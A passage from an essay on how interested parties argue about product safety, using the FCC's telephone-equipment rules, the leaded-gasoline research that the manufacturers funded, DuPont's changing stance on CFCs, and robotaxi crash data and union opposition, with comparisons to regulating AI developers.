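The FCC chose certification, and under orders it issued in 1975 and 1976, a manufacturer could register a type of equipment by showing that it met the technical specifications. Customers could then plug any unit of that type straight into the network, while unregistered equipment still needed AT&T's box. The same rule applied to the telephone companies' own new products, so AT&T could no longer demand a level of safety from its rivals that its own new telephones did not meet. The FCC exempted nearly all the equipment the telephone companies already had in use.

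Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the programme, and the 4th Circuit upheld it in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). By then the challengers were arguing mostly about legal authority and money. The states had kept basic household service cheap by overcharging for business switchboards and extension telephones, and they feared that competition would end this. The judges answered that states could raise the subsidy from other charges. Cheap household service is a respectable aim, but it has nothing to do with electric shocks or billing tones, and the safety ban had protected the subsidy without anyone having to defend it openly.

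The companies' objections were still somewhat useful, because the FCC simplified the programme in response to their suggestions. The companies themselves estimated that this saved $250 million.

Customers who bought registered equipment no longer had to pay for the telephone company's connecting box. Before registration, someone connecting a computer with their own modem, which turns data into sound and back, could hold a telephone handset against it or wire it through the box. By the early 1980s, home computer owners could buy modems that plugged straight into the wall. Whether the average household paid less overall is harder to say, because competition reduced the overcharges that had subsidised basic service, and the break-up of AT&T in 1984 changed telephone charges again.

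Registered equipment evidently did the network no serious harm. In its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001), the FCC handed the technical criteria and equipment approval to private bodies, and expected no measurable increase in the risk of harm. Manufacturers can now certify their own products after testing them. The FCC would hardly have relaxed the rules this far if registered equipment had been damaging the network for twenty-five years, but its decision is only indirect evidence, since it also wanted to cut costs and delays.

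The FCC still prohibits four harms: electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the companies' equipment, billing malfunctions, and worse service for anyone not on the call. The last preserves the distinction Bazelon drew in the Hush-A-Phone case.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AT&T's claim of "harm to the network" could have justified banning any attachment. It became useful once engineers had divided it into separate harms, each with a known cause and a limit that someone outside AT&T could check. Parts of the argument about AI can be divided in the same way. If a developer warns that a rival's open-weight model is dangerous, a regulator can ask, as Strassburg did, exactly what damage it would do and how. The developer might answer that the model helps amateurs make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and outside evaluators can test for both.

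Other parts are much harder to divide. A telephone could affect the network only through a pair of wires, where engineers could measure the effect, and they had decades of experience with what went wrong. An AI model can do harm through the people who follow its advice or the software it controls. Users also keep finding abilities that the developer did not test for, so a model could pass every test on a regulator's list and still be dangerous in a way nobody had thought of. A telephone company could also disconnect a faulty answering machine, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model.

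For these reasons, Johnson's reply to the examiner, that nobody had demonstrated the wider risk, would be less reassuring if someone made it about AI. But people can defend almost any ban by appealing to unknown dangers, as the examiner did with AT&T's. A developer that uses this argument to restrict its rivals should at least accept the same restriction on its own models, since it cannot list all of their dangers either.

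## Leaded gasoline and research paid for by its makers

AT&T wanted to keep other companies' equipment off the telephone network until somebody showed that it was harmless, whereas the makers of leaded gasoline wanted to keep selling their product until somebody showed that it did harm. For nearly fifty years nobody showed this to the government's satisfaction, partly because the makers paid for most of the research.

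A gasoline engine gets more work out of its fuel if it compresses the fuel and air more before the spark. With the gasoline of the 1920s, this made the mixture burn much too fast, with a knocking noise that worried drivers and could damage the engine. In December 1921, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors (GM) in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon stopped the knock. The additive cost about a cent per gallon of gasoline (Kovarik 2005, *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*). Midgley calculated that GM could make three cents a gallon on a fifth of the market, or about $36 million a year.

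Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. The next year GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, whose name left out the word "lead".

People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), Rosner and Markowitz describe how the US Surgeon General asked the chemical company DuPont in 1922 whether anyone had considered the additive's effect on public health. Midgley replied that they had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. GM then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. By August 1924 the contract gave Ethyl the right to approve the bureau's findings before publication.

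### Deaths at Bayway

In late October 1924, five of the 49 people who worked on the additive at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died within days of one another, and another 35 had tremors, hallucinations or other signs of severe lead poisoning. Workers had already died at plants in Dayton and in Deepwater, New Jersey. Midgley washed his hands in the pure additive in front of reporters to show that it was safe, although he had recently taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

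New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded gasoline. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that it had found little danger to the public in its experiments.

The dead men had handled the concentrated additive, while a motorist's gasoline contained at most about one part in 1,300. Their deaths therefore proved little about exhaust fumes, and Ethyl's defenders were right to treat the danger in the factory and the danger on the street as separate questions. This separation also suited them, because better machinery could make a factory safer. Alice Hamilton, the leading American authority on industrial lead poisoning, asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?"

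An unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* reported that evidence from health officials supported the "complete safety" of leaded gasoline for the public. According to *Manipulating Science Manipulating Us* (Rosner, 2026), the editorial's author, Emery Hayhurst, sat on the journal's editorial committee and secretly consulted for the manufacturers. Rosner declares his own interest as a witness for plaintiffs in pollution lawsuits.

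### The conference of May 1925

Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and the Surgeon General held a conference in Washington on 20 May. He said there that no federal law let him stop sales of the additive even if it proved harmful. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) gives both sides' arguments at length.

Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, used measurements of carbon monoxide in city streets to estimate how much lead people would inhale. If all the lead in the fuel left through the exhaust, someone who spent ten hours in heavy traffic would inhale about half a milligram. One authority held that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henderson acknowledged that some lead would stay in the muffler, so his estimate was an upper limit.

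Robert Kehoe, a young doctor at the University of Cincinnati whom GM had hired the year before, reported an experiment in which he dripped leaded gasoline on the skin of some guinea pigs and left others untreated. When he killed several for analysis, the untreated animals contained almost as much lead as the treated ones. He blamed dust from cans of the additive that the company had stored in the same room, and admitted that it had spoiled the experiment. Henderson thought the contamination was a fair example of what happens when lead is left exposed.

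Kehoe also promised that if anyone showed leaded gasoline was an actual hazard to the public, its makers would stop selling it at once. Until then, he argued, a product this useful should be "treated solely on the basis of facts" and not abandoned because of opinions. M. DeM. Touart, a hospital director who had treated Bayway workers, suggested instead that Ethyl should hold the product back until someone proved conclusively that it was not poisonous.

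Touart's rule would have been very hard to satisfy, because nobody can prove conclusively that a substance never harms anyone. But under Kehoe's rule the public would breathe the exhaust during the research, and the promise to stop had no legal force.

### 252 men in Ohio

The conference asked for a committee of seven experts, paid only from public funds, to report by January. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes how the committee's staff examined 252 men. Only the doctor who took each man's work history knew which group the man was in. Among other tests, the staff checked for stippled red blood cells, whose small dark spots can be a sign of lead.

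| Group | Men | Share with stippled cells |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary gasoline | 36 | 12% |
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 | 12% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary gasoline | 21 | Higher than the drivers |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded gasoline | 57 | Higher still |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | Over 90% |

The drivers who used leaded gasoline had no more lead in their stools than the other drivers. Garage workers who handled it had absorbed somewhat more lead than those who did not, but none showed clear symptoms of poisoning. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for banning leaded gasoline, as long as states regulated it.

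The comparison had much the same fault as Kehoe's work with guinea pigs, because the men who used ordinary gasoline had absorbed lead too. Some of them worked in garages with lead in the dust, and all of them lived in the part of Ohio where leaded gasoline had first come into general use. The committee noticed lead in the first group of drivers but could not say where it came from. Its staff had counted stippled cells only in the five groups, so it had no count for people in other jobs. They found similar amounts of lead in the stools of ten laboratory workers in Washington, but that showed only what was usual in a city in 1925.

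The error is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose a person with no exposure to human uses of lead would carry 1 unit of it, pipes, paint, food and other people's exhaust add 4 units, and leaded fuel in a driver's own car adds half a unit. Drivers who don't use leaded fuel would carry 5 units, and drivers who do would carry 5.5. The study would report a 10 percent difference but would not show that both groups carried at least five times the natural amount.

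The factory workers were useful for checking that the tests could detect lead poisoning, but they were a poor standard for judging safety. The committee called the extra lead in garage workers "slight" compared with the factory workers', even though numerous men in those factories had already been poisoned.

The study was also small. It covered 134 men who used or handled leaded gasoline, typically for about two years, and no women or children. If the fuel had poisoned one in every hundred such men, the doctors would still have had roughly a one-in-four chance of finding no case.

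The committee knew most of this. It warned that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead caused "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character", and it urged Congress to pay for continuing the investigation. This was a better plan than Kehoe's or Touart's, since it would have let sales continue while people with no stake in the sales watched for harm.

Sales resumed in June 1926, and the publicly funded follow-up never took place. Kehoe explained that because the committee had found no immediate danger, further studies should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned".

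### Kehoe's rule and Kehoe's laboratory

The lead industry built and equipped a laboratory for Robert Kehoe at the University of Cincinnati, funded most of his research and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, adds that he was also Ethyl's medical director. In 1966 Kehoe told a Senate committee that his laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population with the manufacturers' money.

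The manufacturers lost nothing if that research took decades, because sales continued. Anyone who wanted a restriction had to show harm at ordinary exposure, which meant following many people for years. The government had left that work to Ethyl, so only the manufacturers were paying anyone to collect the evidence critics needed.

Kehoe had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years, and he chose to watch for recognisable poisoning. From this work he set a threshold of 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, below which he considered lead harmless to adults. A child who learned to read more slowly because of lead would not have counted as poisoned, and nobody at the laboratory was looking for such children.

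He also found that people with steady exposure excreted about as much lead as they took in, and he treated this balance as reassuring. But the amount of lead in the body can be steady and still be high. Since he found lead in almost everyone, he concluded that some lead in the body was natural. If growing traffic had raised the amount in ordinary people, comparing them with one another would not have revealed the increase.

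Outsiders who found evidence of harm had to overcome objections from the industry's experts. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children with a history of lead poisoning. According to Kovarik, lead companies offered to support his research and threatened to sue him when he refused. Under Kehoe's rule, sales continued as long as the evidence was uncertain, and every study leaves some uncertainty. The industry then cited the lack of proof as evidence that its product was safe.

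That lack of proof was weak evidence of safety. A listener might start with a 30 percent estimate that ordinary exposure does serious harm. Finding no such harm should lower that estimate to 4 percent if the research had a 90 percent chance of detecting the harm if it existed, but only to 29 percent if that chance was 5 percent. Kehoe could have produced such weak evidence without falsifying anything, as could many of the funded researchers in medicine and tobacco.

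### The manufacturers' defence

Better fuel did let carmakers build more powerful and efficient engines. The manufacturers' data were also real. Americans had bought about 300 million gallons of leaded gasoline by May 1925, and the committee's inquiries around Dayton and Cincinnati found no confirmed poisoning from its use as fuel. The president of the American Public Health Association told the conference that city statistics gave no grounds for a ban. Kehoe was right that ordinary people had lead in their bodies, though a Harvard expert at the conference denied it. Ethyl had also acted on some dangers, for instance by withdrawing the small cans of concentrate that filling stations had mixed by hand.

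Some AI companies now ask legislators for evidence before a ban, which is a reasonable request. Ethyl's request for evidence would have been fairer if the company had supported independent research.

The manufacturers exaggerated lead's benefit by claiming that it had no substitute. Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene also reduced knocking. In September 1925 Frank Howard of Standard Oil, who had called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" at the conference, told GM privately that benzene blends were as good or better. Benzene is poisonous, and alcohol had to make up at least a tenth of the fuel. Even so, the benefit to weigh against the health risk was lead's advantage over the next best additive, which was largely its low price.

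### A geochemist and a box of teeth

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject while using lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from the air, his clothes and his hair contaminated his samples, so he developed ways to keep it out. In 1965 he published an estimate that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead.

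Patterson put the natural concentration of lead in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre and the concentration in cities at more than 1 microgram. Kehoe had concluded from his experiments that up to about 100 micrograms was safe. City air therefore contained more than 2,000 times the natural amount of lead, but about a hundredth of Kehoe's limit.

These measurements undermined Kehoe's idea of a normal lead level, but they did not show that anyone was ill. Patterson went further than his evidence when he wrote that Americans suffered "severe chronic lead insult". Kehoe reviewed the article before publication, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" and recommended printing the article so that others could demolish it. Patterson then lost research funding, and oil executives on his university's board pressed his dean to dismiss him. Later work on Arctic ice and seabed mud supported his conclusions.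 A 2025 review, *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, estimates that leaded gasoline at its peak raised lead in airborne particles to between 100 and 2,600 times the natural level.

The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman found evidence of harm at ordinary levels of lead exposure. He and his colleagues collected baby teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren who had never been diagnosed with lead poisoning. They used teeth because teeth store lead for years, while blood mostly shows recent exposure, so a blood test at school age can miss lead a child took in as a toddler. They reported in 1979 that children with more lead in their teeth did worse in school and on intelligence tests, even after allowing for differences in family background.

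Families differ in ways that researchers can't fully measure, so one study of this kind could not settle the matter, but researchers in other countries found similar results. In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dismissed the charge. A law firm representing Ethyl prompted another investigation in 1991. Kovarik reports that this investigation vindicated Needleman's methods and conclusions, but Needleman worried that such attacks would deter younger scientists.

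### Taking the lead out

The American phase-down began before Needleman published. In 1972 the EPA proposed limits on health grounds and argued that the law did not require irrefutable evidence of harm. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline* reports that the official in charge had trouble finding scientists who would support the proposal publicly.

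GM's interests had changed by then. It had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and it wanted to use catalytic converters to meet new pollution limits. Lead ruins these converters, so from the mid-1970s most new American cars needed unleaded fuel, regardless of what people believed about lead's effects on children's health.

Ethyl sued over the EPA's rules and won before a panel of judges in 1974. The full appeals court reversed that decision in 1976, holding that the Clean Air Act was precautionary and that the agency did not have to prove actual harm before regulating. The average gallon of gasoline contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973. The limit was 0.1 grams by 1986, and the United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles from 1996.

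In the mid-1970s, American children under six had an average of 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. By Kovarik's figures, the average had fallen 78 percent by 1996, to 3.6. Health officials had meanwhile lowered their threshold for lead poisoning in children to 10 micrograms, which is below the mid-1970s average.

Other sources of lead declined too. The government banned lead paint for homes in 1977, and food companies stopped sealing cans with lead solder. But old paint stayed on the walls, and average blood lead still fell by nearly half by 1980, according to Caltech's *Getting Lead Out*. Blood lead also fell in other countries as they removed lead from gasoline, so it is hard to credit American paint rules with most of the change. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* explains that researchers now link lead to lower IQ in children and to heart disease, stroke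 and early death in adults, and know of no safe level.

Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

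## DuPont and the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals

Thomas Midgley, who discovered the lead additive for gasoline, also led the General Motors team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the late 1920s. CFCs replaced ammonia and other dangerous gases in refrigerators, and manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, make plastic foam and clean electronics. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It resisted limits on CFCs for about a decade, then supported them once it had a good chance of profiting from a ban. The danger was real regardless of DuPont's motives, because CFCs were destroying the ozone layer.

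### How CFCs destroy ozone

The ozone layer, roughly 10 to 30 miles up in the stratosphere, absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer and damage crops. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the air.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out in 1974 what would happen to them. CFCs are so stable that they survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms (Cl). The chlorine then reacts with ozone (O₃):

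Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together these reactions turn an ozone molecule and a loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom is left unchanged and can react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

### From doubt to a phase-out

DuPont responded by calling for research. It and other chemical companies put $3 million to $5 million into academic studies, and it told Congress that regulators could safely wait two or three years for the results. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) quotes DuPont's 1975 pledge to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". Robert Kehoe had made much the same promise about leaded gasoline fifty years earlier. According to Greenpeace's critical report *Du Pont*, the company's chairman told a trade magazine in 1975 that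 the ozone theory was "a science fiction tale".

Companies that bought CFCs began to abandon them before the government acted. Johnson Wax, which made household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed, and federal agencies then phased out most aerosol uses.

In 1980 the EPA proposed limits on other uses, and DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose them. One of the industry's main arguments was that nobody had seen ozone decline. In a 1981 paper in the records of UNEP, the UN's environment programme, chemical manufacturers cited three analyses of ozone measurements from the 1970s, including one by DuPont. All three found a small increase, with a margin of error that just allowed for a slight decrease.

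The measurements were real, but they were weak evidence that CFCs were safe. In the same paper, the manufacturers cited calculations that CFCs, carbon dioxide and jet aircraft together would cause no significant change in ozone until after 2000. By those calculations, nobody should have expected to see a significant loss in the 1970s, even if Molina and Rowland were right.

For a while, new scientific estimates favoured DuPont. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would deplete ozone by 16 percent, but its 1982 and 1983 reports lowered the estimate to 2 to 4 percent. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

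In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a much larger and faster loss than anyone had predicted. Researchers did not yet agree whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence using models like those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization. CFC production was growing again, and they found that further growth would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario. They recommended freezing production at its current level, and senior managers agreed.

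That September DuPont publicly supported a worldwide limit on emissions, but it still saw no immediate hazard from current emissions, and its statement did not mention the Antarctic hole. It argued that a limit was prudent because scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth and might need decades to do so. In the late 1970s the company had treated uncertainty as a reason to wait. It explained the change by saying that it had expected quick answers then and that world production had not been growing. That explanation is reasonable, but it also suited a company whose position had changed for other reasons.

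In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty requiring them to cut CFCs by about half by the end of the century. Three American senators asked DuPont in February 1988 to stop making CFCs, and its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. According to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline of the dispute, DuPont reversed its position three weeks after its refusal and said it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available.

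McFarland, who worked for DuPont, was the panel's only member from industry. When Heckert refused the senators, McFarland was working on the report that would lead DuPont to change its position, but may have had to keep the findings confidential until the panel published them.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

Critics suspect that DuPont wanted governments to ban cheap CFCs so that it could sell expensive substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe mostly agree, though they think the ozone hole and the threat of American rules also mattered. The two most common CFCs earned DuPont little, because large customers demanded discounts and the industry had too many factories. Substitutes were forecast to sell for five to ten times as much. Making them also required difficult engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, which would keep out smaller producers.

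DuPont could gain from a ban even if it sold much less. To use invented figures, suppose it sells 100 pounds of a CFC at $1 a pound and keeps 5 cents of each dollar, for a profit of $5. After a ban, it sells only 40 pounds of a substitute, but at $7 a pound, and keeps 15 cents of each dollar after paying for its new factories. Its profit is now $42. Customers might not object strongly. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18 to the price of the refrigerator.

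DuPont could not have switched from CFCs to substitutes alone, because customers would have kept buying CFCs from other producers. Heckert later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" on price. They would have a market only if a rule covered every producer.

Some observers have suggested that expiring patents influenced DuPont's change of position, but DuPont officials denied this. Their denial is credible for the original CFC patents, because American patents then lasted 17 years and those from around 1930 would have expired long before the change. New patents on substitutes, or on ways of making them, could still have added to the profits DuPont expected.

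DuPont's research spending suggests that it had not planned all this for years. A company preparing for a ban would have kept working on substitutes, but DuPont withdrew its funding for them in the early 1980s, and in 1986 it still estimated that it needed about five years to sell them in volume. Maxwell and Briscoe describe its progress as limited, although European producers suspected that it had made a secret breakthrough.

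The industry also had legal reasons to change course. In 1980 the EPA formally found that CFC emissions were dangerous, but it did not act on the finding. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, and the settlement required the agency to decide on domestic production by 1986, according to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*. Steed and the director of the Alliance both thought strict American rules were certain to come unless the industry acted first.

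A treaty was much better for DuPont than rules that applied only in the United States. After the American restrictions on aerosols, European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays, and American manufacturers lost an estimated fifth of the world market. DuPont would support the Montreal Protocol only if American officials could assure it that European producers would gain no advantage. It would have had this reason to want a treaty even without substitutes to sell.

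DuPont told Congress in 2007 that it had made its 1988 commitment voluntarily, based on the Ozone Trends Panel's report. One of its managers had testified earlier that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. This may well be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe point out that managers had already considered the commercial prospects in 1986 and did not need to discuss them again.

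The timing of DuPont's decisions does not settle whether it acted on evidence or for profit. DuPont supported limits in 1986, before scientists had confirmed what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, which suggests that evidence was not its only reason. Its reversal in March 1988 came so soon after the panel's report that the report must have mattered, either because it convinced managers that ozone was disappearing or because they expected it to bring faster regulation. Profit alone does not explain the refusal on 4 March well, unless DuPont feared losing CFC sales before its substitutes were ready.

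The prospect of selling substitutes probably made DuPont willing to accept evidence that it would otherwise have resisted for longer. Anyone in 1986 who thought DuPont was supporting limits against its own interest would have given that support too much weight.

### Measurements from people with nothing to sell

Researchers could find out whether CFCs were destroying ozone without settling DuPont's motives. In 1987, they flew instruments over Antarctica and detected chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations above. ClO forms when chlorine reacts with ozone, so its presence was direct evidence that the reaction was happening there. The researchers would not have expected to find so much ClO if winds had simply brought in air that contained less ozone.

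The scientists who made the key measurements worked mainly for NASA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and universities. Alarming results might have brought them more research money, but they had no stake in substitutes, and other teams could check their readings with instruments on the ground, on balloons and on satellites. McFarland's membership of the Ozone Trends Panel is also a weak reason to doubt its findings, because they contradicted the position that DuPont's chairman had just defended. People who now question the motives of AI companies that support limits on AI have fewer outside measurements to consult.

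Researchers have also observed what happened after the ban. Governments have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons between 1990 and 2010.

The next hole was much larger, averaging 9.6 million square miles at the height of the 2026 season, the seventh-largest area in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes this to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which enlarged the area of very cold air where icy clouds help chlorine destroy ozone. The hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still as common as in 2000. The size of the hole in any one year is therefore poor evidence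 of the treaty's effect.

The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if countries kept their current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

The ozone layer may take longer to recover because the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Governments had assumed that only 0.5 percent of these would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that the emissions are slowing recovery, and Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) puts the delay at about seven years.

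### The pace of the ban and the choice of substitutes

We can learn much more from DuPont's interests about the remedies it supported than about the hazard. The EPA and environmental groups wanted to eliminate CFCs within ten years, while DuPont preferred twenty or thirty. In January 1990 DuPont testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that the company adopted 1996 as its own target for phasing out CFCs in October 1991, after UN bodies found that ozone was disappearing faster than expected.

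The transition was easier than DuPont had warned. Demand for the main CFCs fell faster than the company had expected, and the higher price of substitutes was not a major obstacle. Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with water-based solutions, or changed their manufacturing so that the boards needed no cleaning, rather than wait for a new DuPont solvent. DuPont therefore lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business, so it did not get everything it had hoped for from the ban.

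DuPont's preferred replacements included hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere but still destroy some ozone. The company hoped to use them to meet up to 40 percent of future demand for CFCs. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, a DuPont spokesman urged Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready for every use. The company also argued that customers without HCFCs would keep using CFCs for longer. This argument had merit, because even the worst HCFC on the market did far less damage to ozone than the CFCs it replaced, but it did not justify using HCFCs indefinitely. In 1990 Congress set limits that included an eventual ban on the most widely used HCFC. It also taxed some of the extra profit that companies could make as CFCs became scarce.

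DuPont also developed hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and so do not destroy ozone as CFCs do. But they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a pound of HFC-134a, which carmakers adopted for air conditioning, warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as a pound of carbon dioxide. CFCs warm it even more, so switching to HFCs helped the climate, but some alternatives that DuPont did not sell would have helped more.

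In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce the use of HFCs. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

By then DuPont had spun off its refrigerant business as Chemours, which had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in HFOs, a newer family of coolants. The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours's chief executive met the head of the EPA in May 2017, and that the company wanted the agency's help promoting HFOs and holding off more environmentally friendly competitors.

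## Self-driving cars, drivers' unions and crash data

Scientists could measure the ozone layer without relying on DuPont. Robotaxis, which are driverless taxis, are one of the few AI products with a comparable public record. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and federal rules require it to report its crashes. Drivers' unions say that robotaxis are unsafe, and Waymo says that keeping them off the road gets people hurt. Drivers could lose their livelihoods and Waymo could lose its market, so each side would probably say the same thing whatever the crash reports contained.

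### A human in every vehicle

Unions have mostly asked for a person on board. In California the Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, backed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained operator in every heavy self-driving truck. The legislature passed both, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them. Another 2024 bill that would have let cities license robotaxis failed in the legislature.

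The Teamsters sued several California state agencies over the state's new rules on self-driving trucks (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). Reports differ on how many jobs the union says are at risk. The figure is about 400,000 in Bonk (2026), *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, and 200,000 in Carscoops (2026), *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs*.

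In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance that would require a human safety operator in every self-driving car. Drivers won more at the state level, where Governor Maura Healey had planned to legalise driverless ride services in an economic development bill but dropped the provision after labour leaders met her economic development secretary (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). Some of those leaders came from the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 people. At a committee hearing in October 2026, several groups warned of economic and safety risks (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*).

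New York law requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel. New York City let Waymo begin testing in 2025 with a specialist in the driver's seat. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing robotaxis in the state outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan a month later because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers had opposed it. Taxi owners in the city have a further stake because they hold medallions, which are licences that the city limits in number. Medallions lose value when passengers have alternatives.

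Minneapolis nearly adopted the unions' remedy, a human monitor in the driver's seat. Council members who wanted it cited both safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026). The monitors would have earned at least a minimum wage (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Hughes thought protecting jobs was the bigger motive (*Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, 2026). The mayor vetoed the ordinance, and in October the council failed to override him (FOX 9, *Driverless rideshares*, 2026).

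A monitor might prevent some crashes, but people are bad at watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver, and investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. The cost is more certain than the benefit, since a monitor paid $16 an hour for twelve hours a day would add about $70,000 a year per car. A company that has to pay for a person as well as the sensors has little reason to build a driverless car, so the rule would work much like a ban.

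### The companies' case against delay

Operators want state laws that clearly permit driverless service and that cities can't override. In Illinois, a bill for a pilot programme has stalled while ride-hail drivers warn of job losses (Shepherd, 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*).

The companies argue that each month of delay leads to injuries that robotaxis would have prevented. In an update on its first 170 million miles, Waymo estimated that its cars, which were driving more than 4 million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The general argument comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, cite its estimate that introducing self-driving cars when they are only 10 percent safer than the average driver could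 save about 600,000 American lives over 35 years.

That estimate assumes that the cars are safer and that they replace human driving on a huge scale. A robotaxi that takes a passenger off a bus, or circles empty between fares, adds traffic without removing a human driver. Crash data can test only the first assumption.

### Waymo's figures

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo, covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The largest improvement was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes of this type than human drivers would have had over the same distance (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99), and 91 percent fewer in which an airbag went off (76 to 98). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more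 common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to June 2026, by which time its cars had driven almost five times as far. The figures for human drivers are estimates of the crashes they would have had over the same 271 million miles.

| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | −82% |
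| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
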